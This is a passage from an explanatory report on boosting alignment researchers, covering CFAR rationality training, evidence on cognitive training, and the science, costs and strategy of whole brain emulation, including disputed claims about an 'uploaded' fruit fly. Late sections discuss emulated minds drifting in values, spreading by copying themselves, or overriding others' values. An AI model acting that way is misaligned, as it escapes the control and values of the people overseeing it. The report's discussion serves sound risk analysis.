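By Soares's own guess, one successful recruit was worth more than the improvement in everyone's skills combined. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so an average fellow contributed about a sixth of the output, or 17 per cent. He thought that if one of them had not joined, the team would most likely have been one person smaller. Garrabrant finished his PhD in five months after the 2015 summer programme so that he could start at MIRI sooner, and that effect is easier to believe than an estimated percentage gain in productivity.

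Benson-Tilsen attended the same summer programme. He had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute, but found he did not have to wait for permission. He also said the training had made him a better researcher, naming four techniques and a greater ability to think about the big picture, which he called essential to his work. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists him among that year's new research staff. His later low ranking of training does not contradict this praise, since a method can noticeably help a good researcher and still fall far short of 7 SDs.

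### What founders, funders and critics made of it

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave CFAR just over $1 million in 2016 but expressed doubts about its management. Open Philanthropy had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years, with the possible exception of the 2015 summer programme, which it understood to have been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. It made a final grant of $375,000 in February 2020. CFAR's staff went on sabbatical a few months later, while the pandemic was preventing workshops. CFAR then stayed fairly quiet for about five years, apart from a short series of workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022.

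Salamon later also gave more weight to community than to skill. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) counts about 1,900 people who attended a programme of at least four and a half days, and says that some were drawn into "some sort of magic near our classes" and moved to work at MIRI or start other organisations. Four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, were alumni.

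Critics thought the same social pull did harm. One, commenting on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, wrote that CFAR had not done nearly enough to treat newcomers as "authors of the group narrative", and linked this to the dangers of deferring to others. A former staff member said colleagues had often had agendas, about AI and other things, that they did not always make explicit to participants. Salamon agreed that CFAR had made a mistake in how it set up the community, but said this was separate from what it owed participants as individuals.

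If the critics are right, the training harms research as well as people. Alignment has few tests that can expose a wrong idea, so it depends on researchers openly disagreeing with one another. A course could make each participant a slightly better reasoner and still leave the field worse off if it drew them all towards the same conclusions. No study has measured this effect either.

CFAR tried to answer some of that criticism when it relaunched in 2025. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* asked people to call the organisation "A Center for Applied Rationality", to show that it did not want to be the one authority on the subject. CFAR ran two pilot workshops, in California in November 2025 and in Texas in January 2026. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another near San Francisco for autumn 2026, with goal factoring and other old classes alongside new material.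 At a summer-camp version, about half the material was new, and CFAR promised to treat participants "more obviously as fellow investigators".

Most newcomers to alignment now train outside rationality programs. MATS pairs them with experienced mentors for a research project, and ARENA teaches the engineering skills for experimenting on language models. Both teach people to do the work by having them do some of it, rather than by trying to improve their thinking in general. The wider research on training suggests that this approach is more likely to work.

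### Can training raise intelligence at all?

Psychologists call it near transfer when practising a task helps with similar tasks, and far transfer when it helps with quite different ones. Practice would have to produce far transfer to raise g.

The best-known candidate was a memory exercise called dual n-back. Squares light up one at a time on a grid while a voice reads out letters, and the player presses a key whenever the current square or letter matches the one from a set number of steps earlier. The number of steps goes up as the player improves. Early experiments suggested that a few weeks of this raised scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. Anders reports that Corabi reviewed the evidence in 2011 and considered the question open, partly because the experimenters had given timed tests in unorthodox ways that may have made them invalid.

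Later evidence went against the exercise. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications on working-memory training. People got better at similar memory tasks, but the researchers found no convincing evidence of higher intelligence when the control group had also done some kind of training. That comparison matters because people who know they received the training being tested may try harder on the final test.

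Ordinary schooling has a much better record. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that could separate the effect of school from the tendency of brighter children to stay in school longer. For example, some studies compared people who went to school before and after a country raised its school-leaving age, and others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. An extra year of education raised IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points, depending on the method.

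Education's effect on test scores is real and probably the strongest evidence that teaching can raise measured intelligence. It offers less to alignment researchers, because most have already had close to twenty years of education and the studies mainly concern children and teenagers. A workshop is also far shorter than school, lasting days rather than years. An earlier study by Ritchie and two colleagues, which followed about a thousand Scots from childhood to old age, found that education seemed to improve particular skills directly without raising g.

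### Why mental software is hard to improve

Benson-Tilsen uses "mental software" for methods of thinking, such as mathematical proof or the habit of noticing when one is rationalising. He uses "social software" for ways of organising people so that they think better together. One example is the culture of a productive research group, which keeps its members working on hard questions. Git, which lets many programmers change the same code and merge the results, comes closer to making a group into a single thinking system.

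He thinks progress is slow mainly because nobody can see or properly understand thinking. A programmer whose code fails can send it to a colleague, who runs it, reproduces the fault and fixes it, but a researcher who gets stuck cannot send anyone the thought that went wrong. When Taylor gets unstuck after a session of Focusing, neither she nor her teacher can check whether the technique did it or a break would have worked as well. Teachers therefore have trouble comparing methods or building on one another's improvements.

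Poor feedback makes this worse. tsvibt argues that people have lasting blind spots around important mental tasks where they rarely learn how well they did. Someone with a mistaken theory of alignment may never discover the mistake, whereas a chess player learns within hours that a plan was bad. He adds that such methods depend heavily on circumstances their inventors don't control and compete with hostile ideas already in circulation, which limits how quickly the methods spread and how long they last.

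Proof is an exception that supports his diagnosis. Mathematicians improved their standards of reasoning over centuries because a proof puts the argument on paper, where anyone can look for the faulty step. Brier scores similarly let people check their forecasts of events that resolve soon. Training might work better if it concentrated on skills whose results can be checked in these ways, although the pessimists worry most about the parts of alignment where researchers can't get such feedback in time. AI tools may also change what there is to teach. One of CFAR's donors argued that from 2026 onwards becoming more rational would mostly mean learning to reason with AI systems.

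The case for continuing with training is that it is available now. It needs no surgery, new science or regulatory approval, and it can be given to people who are already doing the research. It is the only route that might improve judgement directly and could start this week. A gain of 5 or 10 per cent would be worth having even if it did nothing to solve the pessimists' larger problem.

Researchers could also test whether the gain is real. A trial with about 175 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 SD, and CFAR has taught more than five times as many people as the trial would need. Judges who did not know who had attended could rate each person's research a year later. Keys rejected a control group in 2014 because it meant keeping people who wanted to come away for a year. But a programme with more good applicants than places already turns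 people away, so it could choose among them by lottery and use the rest as the control group.

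## How would a researcher's brain be turned into a running program, and how far has the work got?

Uploading would copy a researcher's brain into software. The copy would have to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a program a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain by any means, and an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They took the distinction from a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published at Oxford in 2008, when brain emulation was still largely theoretical.

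A language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was gone. A program trained on a researcher's papers could likewise produce more in the same style, but alignment research needs ideas that aren't in the papers yet.

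An emulation needs a scan and a functional model. The scan records which neurons in a particular brain connect to which, and how strongly. The functional model supplies the rules for how neurons respond to input and change over time. Each person needs a separate scan, but most of the rules are probably the same for everyone, so researchers might have to work them out only once.

### From a brain to a wiring map

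Technicians first fix the brain chemically, which locks its molecules in place, and then take it apart, so the original brain does not survive. No scanner for living people comes close to the detail required. Functional MRI resolves about a tenth of a millimetre at best, while seeing individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres, several thousand times finer.

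For electron microscopy, a machine cuts the tissue into sections about 30 nanometres thick and a microscope photographs each one. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for a connectome, or wiring map, of the fruit fly. Bock now wants to make the same fast imaging available across biology.

Expansion microscopy uses an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies and let it swell to about twenty times its original width. A light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, but after a twentyfold expansion, details 200 nanometres apart were only 10 nanometres apart in the original brain.

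Software then traces each neuron from image to image. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and correct the errors. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts needed over 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons of a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million people working for a year.

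Proofreading is quickly becoming less of a bottleneck. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks the project could be done in about five years for $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. For a human brain, that cut would still leave nearly two million years of work, so the software has to improve much more. E11 Bio, a non-profit, is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which antibodies then stain in distinctive colours.

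A wiring map also needs chemical information, because two synapses that look identical in grey electron-microscope images may have different receptors and respond differently to the same signal. In expanded tissue, technicians can add fluorescent antibodies that each stick to one kind of protein. They can distinguish four to six proteins at a time, and up to about 20 over repeated rounds of staining. Nobody knows how many proteins an emulation would need, and Schons acknowledges that it could be hundreds.

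### How much scanning a human brain would take

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If it takes 100 bits to record which neurons each one joins, where it joins them, its type and its strength, the wiring comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits. That is roughly 2 petabytes, which would fit on about a hundred large hard drives.

The images are about a million times the size of the wiring data inside them. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. At two bytes each, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes, which agrees with the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate.

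The table turns the same brain volume into microscope time.

| Method | Speed | Volume per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 20 microscopes take 4 years for a 500 mm³ mouse brain | 6.25 mm³ | about 190,000 |
| Expansion, with a standard light microscope | 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours | 1.35 mm³ | about 900,000 |
| Expansion, with a faster light microscope | 56 times the standard one | 75 mm³ | about 16,000 |

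The first row can be checked against the speed of the microscopes. A scan of a mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, and a fast electron microscope records about 200 million voxels a second. One microscope would therefore need 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years, and 20 microscopes would need about four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so one microscope would need about 192,000 years to scan it.

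The last row is more speculative. It assumes that someone can combine the faster light microscopes with the expansion method. Both exist, but the microscopes don't yet resolve enough detail on their own to trace every neuron. If the combination works, 16,000 microscopes at $175,000–250,000 each would cost $3–4 billion and could finish in a year. Extra rounds of staining would increase the time in proportion. Using electron microscopes instead would cost something like $100 billion. Schons also estimates about $100 billion for a first human connectome, by scaling up from a mouse at current equipment prices.

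### The rules that neurons follow

A scan is a still picture, and programmers have to attach equations to it before anything happens. The simplest equation in wide use describes a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, whose voltage *V* obeys

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + input

Here *V*₀ is the resting voltage and τ sets how quickly the neuron's voltage *V* returns to it. Signals from other neurons push *V* up or down. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, signals to every neuron it connects to, and resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let ions through its membrane, which takes roughly a hundred times as much computation.

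Physiologists have spent decades testing equations of this kind over periods of milliseconds to seconds. Brains also seem to tolerate some error at this level, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak.

Learning is the hardest gap to close. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks some vanish and new ones form. Most models leave out these changes and hold every connection at a fixed strength. A person running on such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory, and so could not do research, which requires remembering the previous step of an argument.

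To learn the rules by which synapses change, scientists would have to examine a synapse in a working brain, then examine it again hours later. But the methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so scientists can use them on each synapse only once. Scientists can observe neurons repeatedly in a dish, but those neurons aren't part of a working brain. Sleep, stress, hormones and the proteins that cells make in response to activity also affect learning.

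An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person permanently on a drug. Benzodiazepines impair memory and common antidepressants alter people's emotional responses, and both work through fairly modest changes in brain chemistry.

A laboratory could tackle the problem by brute force, growing neurons of each type, stimulating them, preserving them at different times and recording what had changed. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs, because nobody has tried to work out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

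Recordings from living brains would help to set the equations, but existing recordings capture very little of the brain's activity. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons roughly 20 times a second, or about 20 million readings a second. Schons calculates that a human brain would need 17.2 trillion readings a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying that knowledge to larger brains that scientists can scan but not fully record.

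Work on the elephantnose fish suggests that this can succeed for a single circuit. The fish finds prey by sensing electric fields, but its own electric pulses interfere, so a circuit in its brain learns to predict the interference and cancel it. In *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*, Perks, Petkova and colleagues (2026) mapped the circuit and combined the map with earlier electrical recordings in a model that keeps learning. They found that the circuit pairs cells that change quickly with cells that change slowly. One of them, Salomon Muller, explains in *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, that the fast cells are more easily disrupted by random noise and the slow ones keep the result stable. But physiologists had studied this circuit for decades, and most of the human brain has no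 comparable recordings.

### What it would cost to run

If researchers had the scan and the rules, they would still need enough computing power to run them. The estimate here starts from the 2025 report's model of a human brain, which divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second.

1. Each synapse takes about 80,000 calculations a second, so 170 trillion synapses take 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The neurons themselves add only another 2 per cent.
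2. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ calculations of this kind a second. Dividing gives about 200,000 chips.
3. Most of that effort is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nearly every update finds that nothing has happened. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it needs perhaps 10 to 50 times less computing overall.
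4. Memory then becomes the limit. At 32 bytes per synapse, including what the emulation needs for learning, the brain takes up about 5 petabytes. Storing some numbers less precisely brings this down to about 3.5. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs roughly 40,000 of them.
5. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $80,000 an hour.

The usual range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Any figure below 40,000 chips assumes that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the person thinks, which nobody has shown in a realistic brain model. Schons gives a figure of 20,000 chips, but for much simpler neurons.

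At $40,000 an hour, the middle of the range, an emulation would cost about 200 times as much as a senior professional, which is too much for an ordinary business. The price matters less for a small team working during a pause, when many of the chips that now train AI might be idle.

### What researchers have built so far

The 2025 report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, but scientists can now record about a hundred times as much data from neurons as they could at the time of the 2008 roadmap. Tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent work on small animals. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

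| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most relevant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten individuals | Crawls and responds to its surroundings |
| Zebrafish larva | roughly 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | Reproduces particular circuits, such as those for eye movement |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Predicts brain activity in feeding and grooming |
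| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | All 86 billion neurons in simplified form, with guessed wiring |

The human model is less advanced than it looks in the table. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran it in 2024 on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain time took ten hours. They inferred the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI scans can't show individual neurons. They also gave each simulated neuron only a fraction of the synapses a real one has. The run showed that a computer can handle a network of that size, but it didn't show that the network thinks.

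The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easy case for emulation, since biologists published its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, an open project begun in 2011, built a virtual worm that crawls. Signals went from its nervous system to its body but not back, and physiologists had measured so few of the worm's ion channels that the team had to borrow values from other animals. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, included feedback from the body and surroundings to the brain and reproduced the worm's zigzag movement. The model does not learn, although real worms can learn to associate a smell with food.

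An experiment from 2023 helps explain the slow progress. Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the worm's wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. The worm is also hard to study because it bends and wriggles so much that the best recordings capture only half of its neurons. Some of these difficulties may therefore not apply to larger animals.

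The fruit fly has given better results. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of an adult female brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled each neuron with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that real flies use for feeding, and this activity matched recordings reasonably well. This is probably the best evidence that wiring alone contains much of what an emulation needs, but it covers only a few reflexes, with most of the simulated brain silent.

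### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

On 8 March 2026 Andregg (2026), the head of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, went much further, calling the company's virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Andregg gave its "behavior accuracy" as 91 per cent but did not explain there how this was scored. A video showed the fly walking across sand, grooming and eating banana beside a flickering image of a brain.

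Two days later the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program works in steps of 15 milliseconds:

- It turns an event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.
- It runs Shiu's brain model for 15 milliseconds.
- It reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and converts their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn left".
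- It passes these to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body that another group had built, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next.

The body came with controllers that its makers had already trained to walk like a fly. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements, and Eon modelled none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique from later that month, points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model and told the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk.

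Another virtual fly supports the objection. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers by sight. An artificial network trained on the movements of real flies controls it. Since the virtual fly moves realistically by imitating real ones, lifelike movement is weak evidence that a program contains a working brain.

Eon's engineers conceded most of this. They had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and they called the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative". They also said learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. Andregg had also acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories.

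Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Kenneth Hayworth, one of the scientists who mapped the male fly's nervous system, called the video misleading, though he thought fly researchers in general were making good progress. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* asked the field to agree on definitions and measures of success. Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels, but Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload before Eon did anything to it.

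Readers of the critique also argued about how exact an upload has to be. One thought crude neuron models would work better in large brains than in the worm's, because each neuron matters less in a large brain. Another replied that a dose of LSD drastically changes a person's thinking, even though it puts only about ten molecules in the brain for each synapse. Random errors may cancel out across billions of neurons, but if a model leaves out a signalling chemical, every neuron that chemical affects will be wrong in the same direction. The worm experiments give reason to worry about such omissions.

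### The male fly map and what comes next

In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map that supplies part of what Eon lacked (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). It includes the brain and nerve cord of the same male fly, joined through an intact neck, so modellers can follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

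Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with 125 million connections. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Januszewski and Jain expect comparisons between the male and female maps to show how much individual flies differ in the parts of the brain that both sexes share. Individual differences matter for uploading because a copy of a researcher has to preserve what distinguishes that person's brain from other people's.

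Their group at Google has also helped release an early data set that covers both the wiring and the activity of one zebrafish brain. Modellers could use data like this to build an emulation from the wiring and test it against the recorded activity. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of zebrafish larvae and fruit flies within three to eight years. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, though he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

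Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not be uploads with one person's memories and personality. A generic brain would know nothing about alignment. If researchers had solved the learning problem, they could try to teach it, but it would need a long education.

### How an upload could become smarter than its original

A perfect upload would be exactly as clever as the person it came from. Engineers could improve on that by running it faster, running several copies, or changing it.

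Running a brain at about five times normal speed looks feasible on 20,000 chips, although Andregg notes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. Every chip has to finish each step before any of them can start the next. A step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so running at ten times normal speed leaves 10 microseconds per step. Each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds just to update them, before any signals travelled between chips. More chips would help up to a point, but at a hundred times normal speed each step would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

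A fivefold speedup is still useful. During a ten-year pause, one researcher could do fifty years' worth of work, at about $8,000 for each hour of thinking. But the researcher would not become better at noticing mistakes, and might spend the fifty years on a bad theory.

Copies would share everything the original knew, so a team of them could begin work without training or introductions. Forecasts put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulated person, the whole stock could run about 2,000 people, and 1 per cent of it could run 20. Copies would also share the original's blind spots. If he had fooled himself about alignment, twenty copies of him would probably agree with one another. Uploading several people who disagreed would reduce this risk, but would need several scans.

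Only editing could take an upload well beyond the best existing researchers. Engineers could add neurons without fitting them inside a skull, or raise the level of one signalling chemical in one brain region more precisely than any drug can. Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody knows which changes would help, but uploads would make it much easier to find out by trial and error.

A good trial of CFAR's training would need about 175 people in each group, mainly because people differ so much. Two versions of one upload would avoid this problem because both would start from the same person. Only around 5 per cent of the usual variation in scores on a good intelligence test comes from chance on the day, so about nine runs of each version would be enough to detect a gain of the same size. The testers could also start every run from the same saved state, so practice wouldn't raise the scores. They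 could keep the changes that worked, discard the rest, and build the next experiment on the result. They would then have to repeat the test on uploads of other people, since a change that helped one person might not help another.

At $40,000 an hour, eighteen runs of a two-hour test would cost about $1.4 million, which is small compared with the cost of the scan. Testing whether an upload did better research would cost far more, because running one copy at normal speed for a working year of 2,000 hours would cost $80 million. Engineers would be tempted to rely on the short test, and might end up with an upload that scored very well on it but was no better at judging its own ideas. They would also have to check whether an edit had changed what the upload cared about, and no test for that exists.

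## Would research towards uploads reduce or increase the danger from AI?

An upload of a trustworthy researcher would start with human values, which nobody knows how to give an AI. But building one would mean learning how brains produce intelligence, and AI companies could use that knowledge long before the first upload ran. People who worry about AI therefore disagree about whether to speed this research up or stop it.

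### The case for uploads before AI

Around 2010 Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that became MIRI, explored emulation as a platform for building safe AI. An accurate upload would care about whatever its original did, so nobody would have to specify its values. Its operators could save its state, see how it behaved in a staged emergency, then restore the saved version and try another test. Copies that passed could work on alignment in parallel, or faster than a living person.

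In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared developing emulations first with developing AI first. People would probably understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, the emulation would inherit human motives, and the transition might be slower. But somebody would still build AI later, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Whether it is safer to build emulations or AI first depends on how dangerous AI would be without emulations. Suppose that AI built first has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that emulations carry a 10 per cent risk of their own but reduce the later risk from AI to 30 per cent. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, so building emulations first cuts the total risk from 50 to 37 per cent. If the risk from AI were only 20 per cent and emulations reduced it to 15, building them first would raise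 the total risk from 20 to 23.5 per cent. Bostrom concluded that only people who are quite pessimistic about managing the arrival of AI should favour building emulations first. He warned that even they might be wrong to fund the work, because it could instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular person's brain.

Interest revived in 2023, when many people had begun to expect powerful AI sooner. About thirty researchers met near Oxford that May. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) sets out three conditions for the strategy to work. Powerful AI must not be too close, a concerted effort must be able to make emulation arrive much sooner, and speeding it up must not create other dangers. Participants disagreed about whether the last condition holds. Lisa Thiergart, who had cut her forecast for dangerous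 AI from ten years to five, wanted emulation researchers to consider keeping technical insights confidential.

Some of the optimism at Oxford now looks misplaced. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, suggested that uploading a person might be possible within five years, with a scan costing under $100 million. Later estimates for the cheapest plausible method are thirty to forty times higher, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

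*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) records rough guesses from sixty people who met in Berkeley a year later. A high-fidelity emulation, built from a brain's wiring and physiology, might cost $2–4 billion and take ten years. A low-fidelity one would leave out most of the biology and instead be a machine-learning model trained on recordings of someone's brain activity and behaviour. The workshop's comparison table gives $1–2 billion and seven years for a human version, but the group that studied it thought it could take up to twenty. The estimates for both kinds of emulation are much more optimistic than Schons's estimate of the late 2040s at best.

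Other supporters accept that uploads will probably come too late. *Digital people could make AI safer* argues that the neuroscience might be useful earlier, for example through better brain-computer interfaces. This argument relies on the by-products of the research, and it doesn't address what other by-products there might be.

### Would an upload keep its values?

An upload could undergo value drift (a change in what a person or an emulation cares about) at the moment of copying. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, described how engineers might understand the cortex well but not the deeper regions that generate drives such as compassion. They could then produce an emulation as clever as the original person but without whatever made that person safe. Byrnes suggested that they might run the emulation for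 a minute or so, before it became deranged, and ask it what felt wrong.

Benson-Tilsen expects errors in an early emulation to be worse than random noise, because whole processes would be missing. The upload might not form new concepts, or might not fear things it should.

Drift could also come later, when engineers try to make the upload smarter. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, points out that drugs already alter people's personalities, and that a large increase in intelligence would be a far bigger intervention. It suggests that the effects might be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose design people control.

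Maria Avramidou of Oxford described a different mechanism at the Berkeley workshop, borrowed from evolutionary theory. Suppose one upload in a hundred is keen to copy itself, and its kind doubles in number every year while the other 99 uploads make no copies. After seven years there are 128 keen uploads, a majority, although no individual has changed its mind. Early uploads would each need thousands of chips, so they could hardly multiply unnoticed. Whoever controlled the chips would instead choose which uploads to copy, and might favour those that worked hard and rarely objected. Avramidou argued that people can shape the conditions that determine which uploads get copied, for example by looking at what rewards an upload for cooperating with humans.

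In 2010, Shulman had raised a related possibility, that competition might favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could keep agreements that ordinary people would break. This might help with global coordination, but the group might also override everyone else's values.

Guarding against drift also raises a moral problem. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss the conflict between making AI systems safe and treating them well. Emulations are a particularly clear case because the saved states that make an upload easy to test would also let its operators put a person through a frightening emergency hundreds of times and erase each copy afterwards.

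### Partial brain emulations come first

In 2024, Benson-Tilsen ranked uploading below germline engineering. After the start-up Flourish announced its funding in June 2026, he argued in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that people should not work towards uploading at all. He is not a neuroscientist and says he formed most of these opinions recently.

He worries about what researchers would have to build on the way to an upload, but he has no objection to a finished one. It could make itself smarter and then find a way to stop AI from killing everyone, and he thinks that would be worth the considerable risk of its values drifting or power corrupting it.

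He calls these intermediate results partial brain emulations, meaning software that reproduces some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a whole person. Such software might not talk or think. One example would be a program that accurately predicted how a single neuron changes over several weeks. He also uses the term for the tools and knowledge needed to make such programs.

Scientists will almost certainly get partial results before they reach an upload, because some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others. Fast electrical signals are easier to record than slow changes in gene activity, and the surface of the brain is easier to reach than its depths. A project could avoid partial results only if its researchers learned almost nothing for most of its duration and then learned everything at once. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that solving nearly all the problems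 would be very good for humanity, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be bad. Most projects that make progress would stop in that range.

AI developers could then enlarge a partial emulation and train it for whatever they wanted. They would only need it to be useful, which is much easier to train for than being human. Benson-Tilsen expects them to do this better than the emulation researchers would, since they already have the staff, the chips and the incentive.

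The company Flourish might want such knowledge. It develops AI models inspired by the brain and has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). It hopes to build models that use much less power than today's. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists, who wants to collect data at several scales to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Benson-Tilsen says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

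He considers several ways for a project to avoid helping such companies:

- **Keep the work secret until an upload runs.** The project would take many years and need many kinds of specialist. People would leave and take their skills with them, and even the news that a method works would help competitors.
- **Copy the brain without understanding it.** A machine that recorded every atom might allow this, but nobody has one. Real researchers would have to build models of neurons and test small emulations, and anyone able to copy a whole brain could copy a piece of cortex first.
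- **Leave out the slow processes behind learning.** An upload that cannot learn would soon stop behaving like the original person, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.
- **Let machine learning fill the gaps.** Engineers could train the missing parts until the whole program performed well. But they would be adding abilities that did not come from a human brain, so the program could behave like a person for half a minute and then gradually become something else.

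The last of these is a serious problem for the low-fidelity emulations discussed at Berkeley, because training would produce nearly all of such a model. The group that studied high-fidelity emulation there also considered its own approach safer.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that AI developers will use the findings of upload research. Benson-Tilsen's impression is that they have taken little from neuroscience so far. He says this is because neuroscientists have not yet discovered much worth taking. That may be right, but it leaves his prediction without a past example. His closest example is AI safety research, which he thinks sped AI up without solving alignment. He includes his own work, and now thinks that he and his co-authors probably should not have published their paper on logical induction.

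He also lists circumstances in which he would be wrong. Partial emulations might be harder to exploit than he expects. A model of the brain's electrical activity alone might be both easy to build and useful. Or a company such as Flourish might discover the brain's learning algorithms first, before anyone had turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then reveal little new, and a race to finish an upload could make sense.

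### Does a wiring map reveal how the brain learns?

Byrnes's 2023 post defends connectomics, the part of the research that maps the brain's wiring. He divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, the cerebellum and some other regions run large learning algorithms, which he thinks are the main source of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives that make pain feel bad and make most people care about others.

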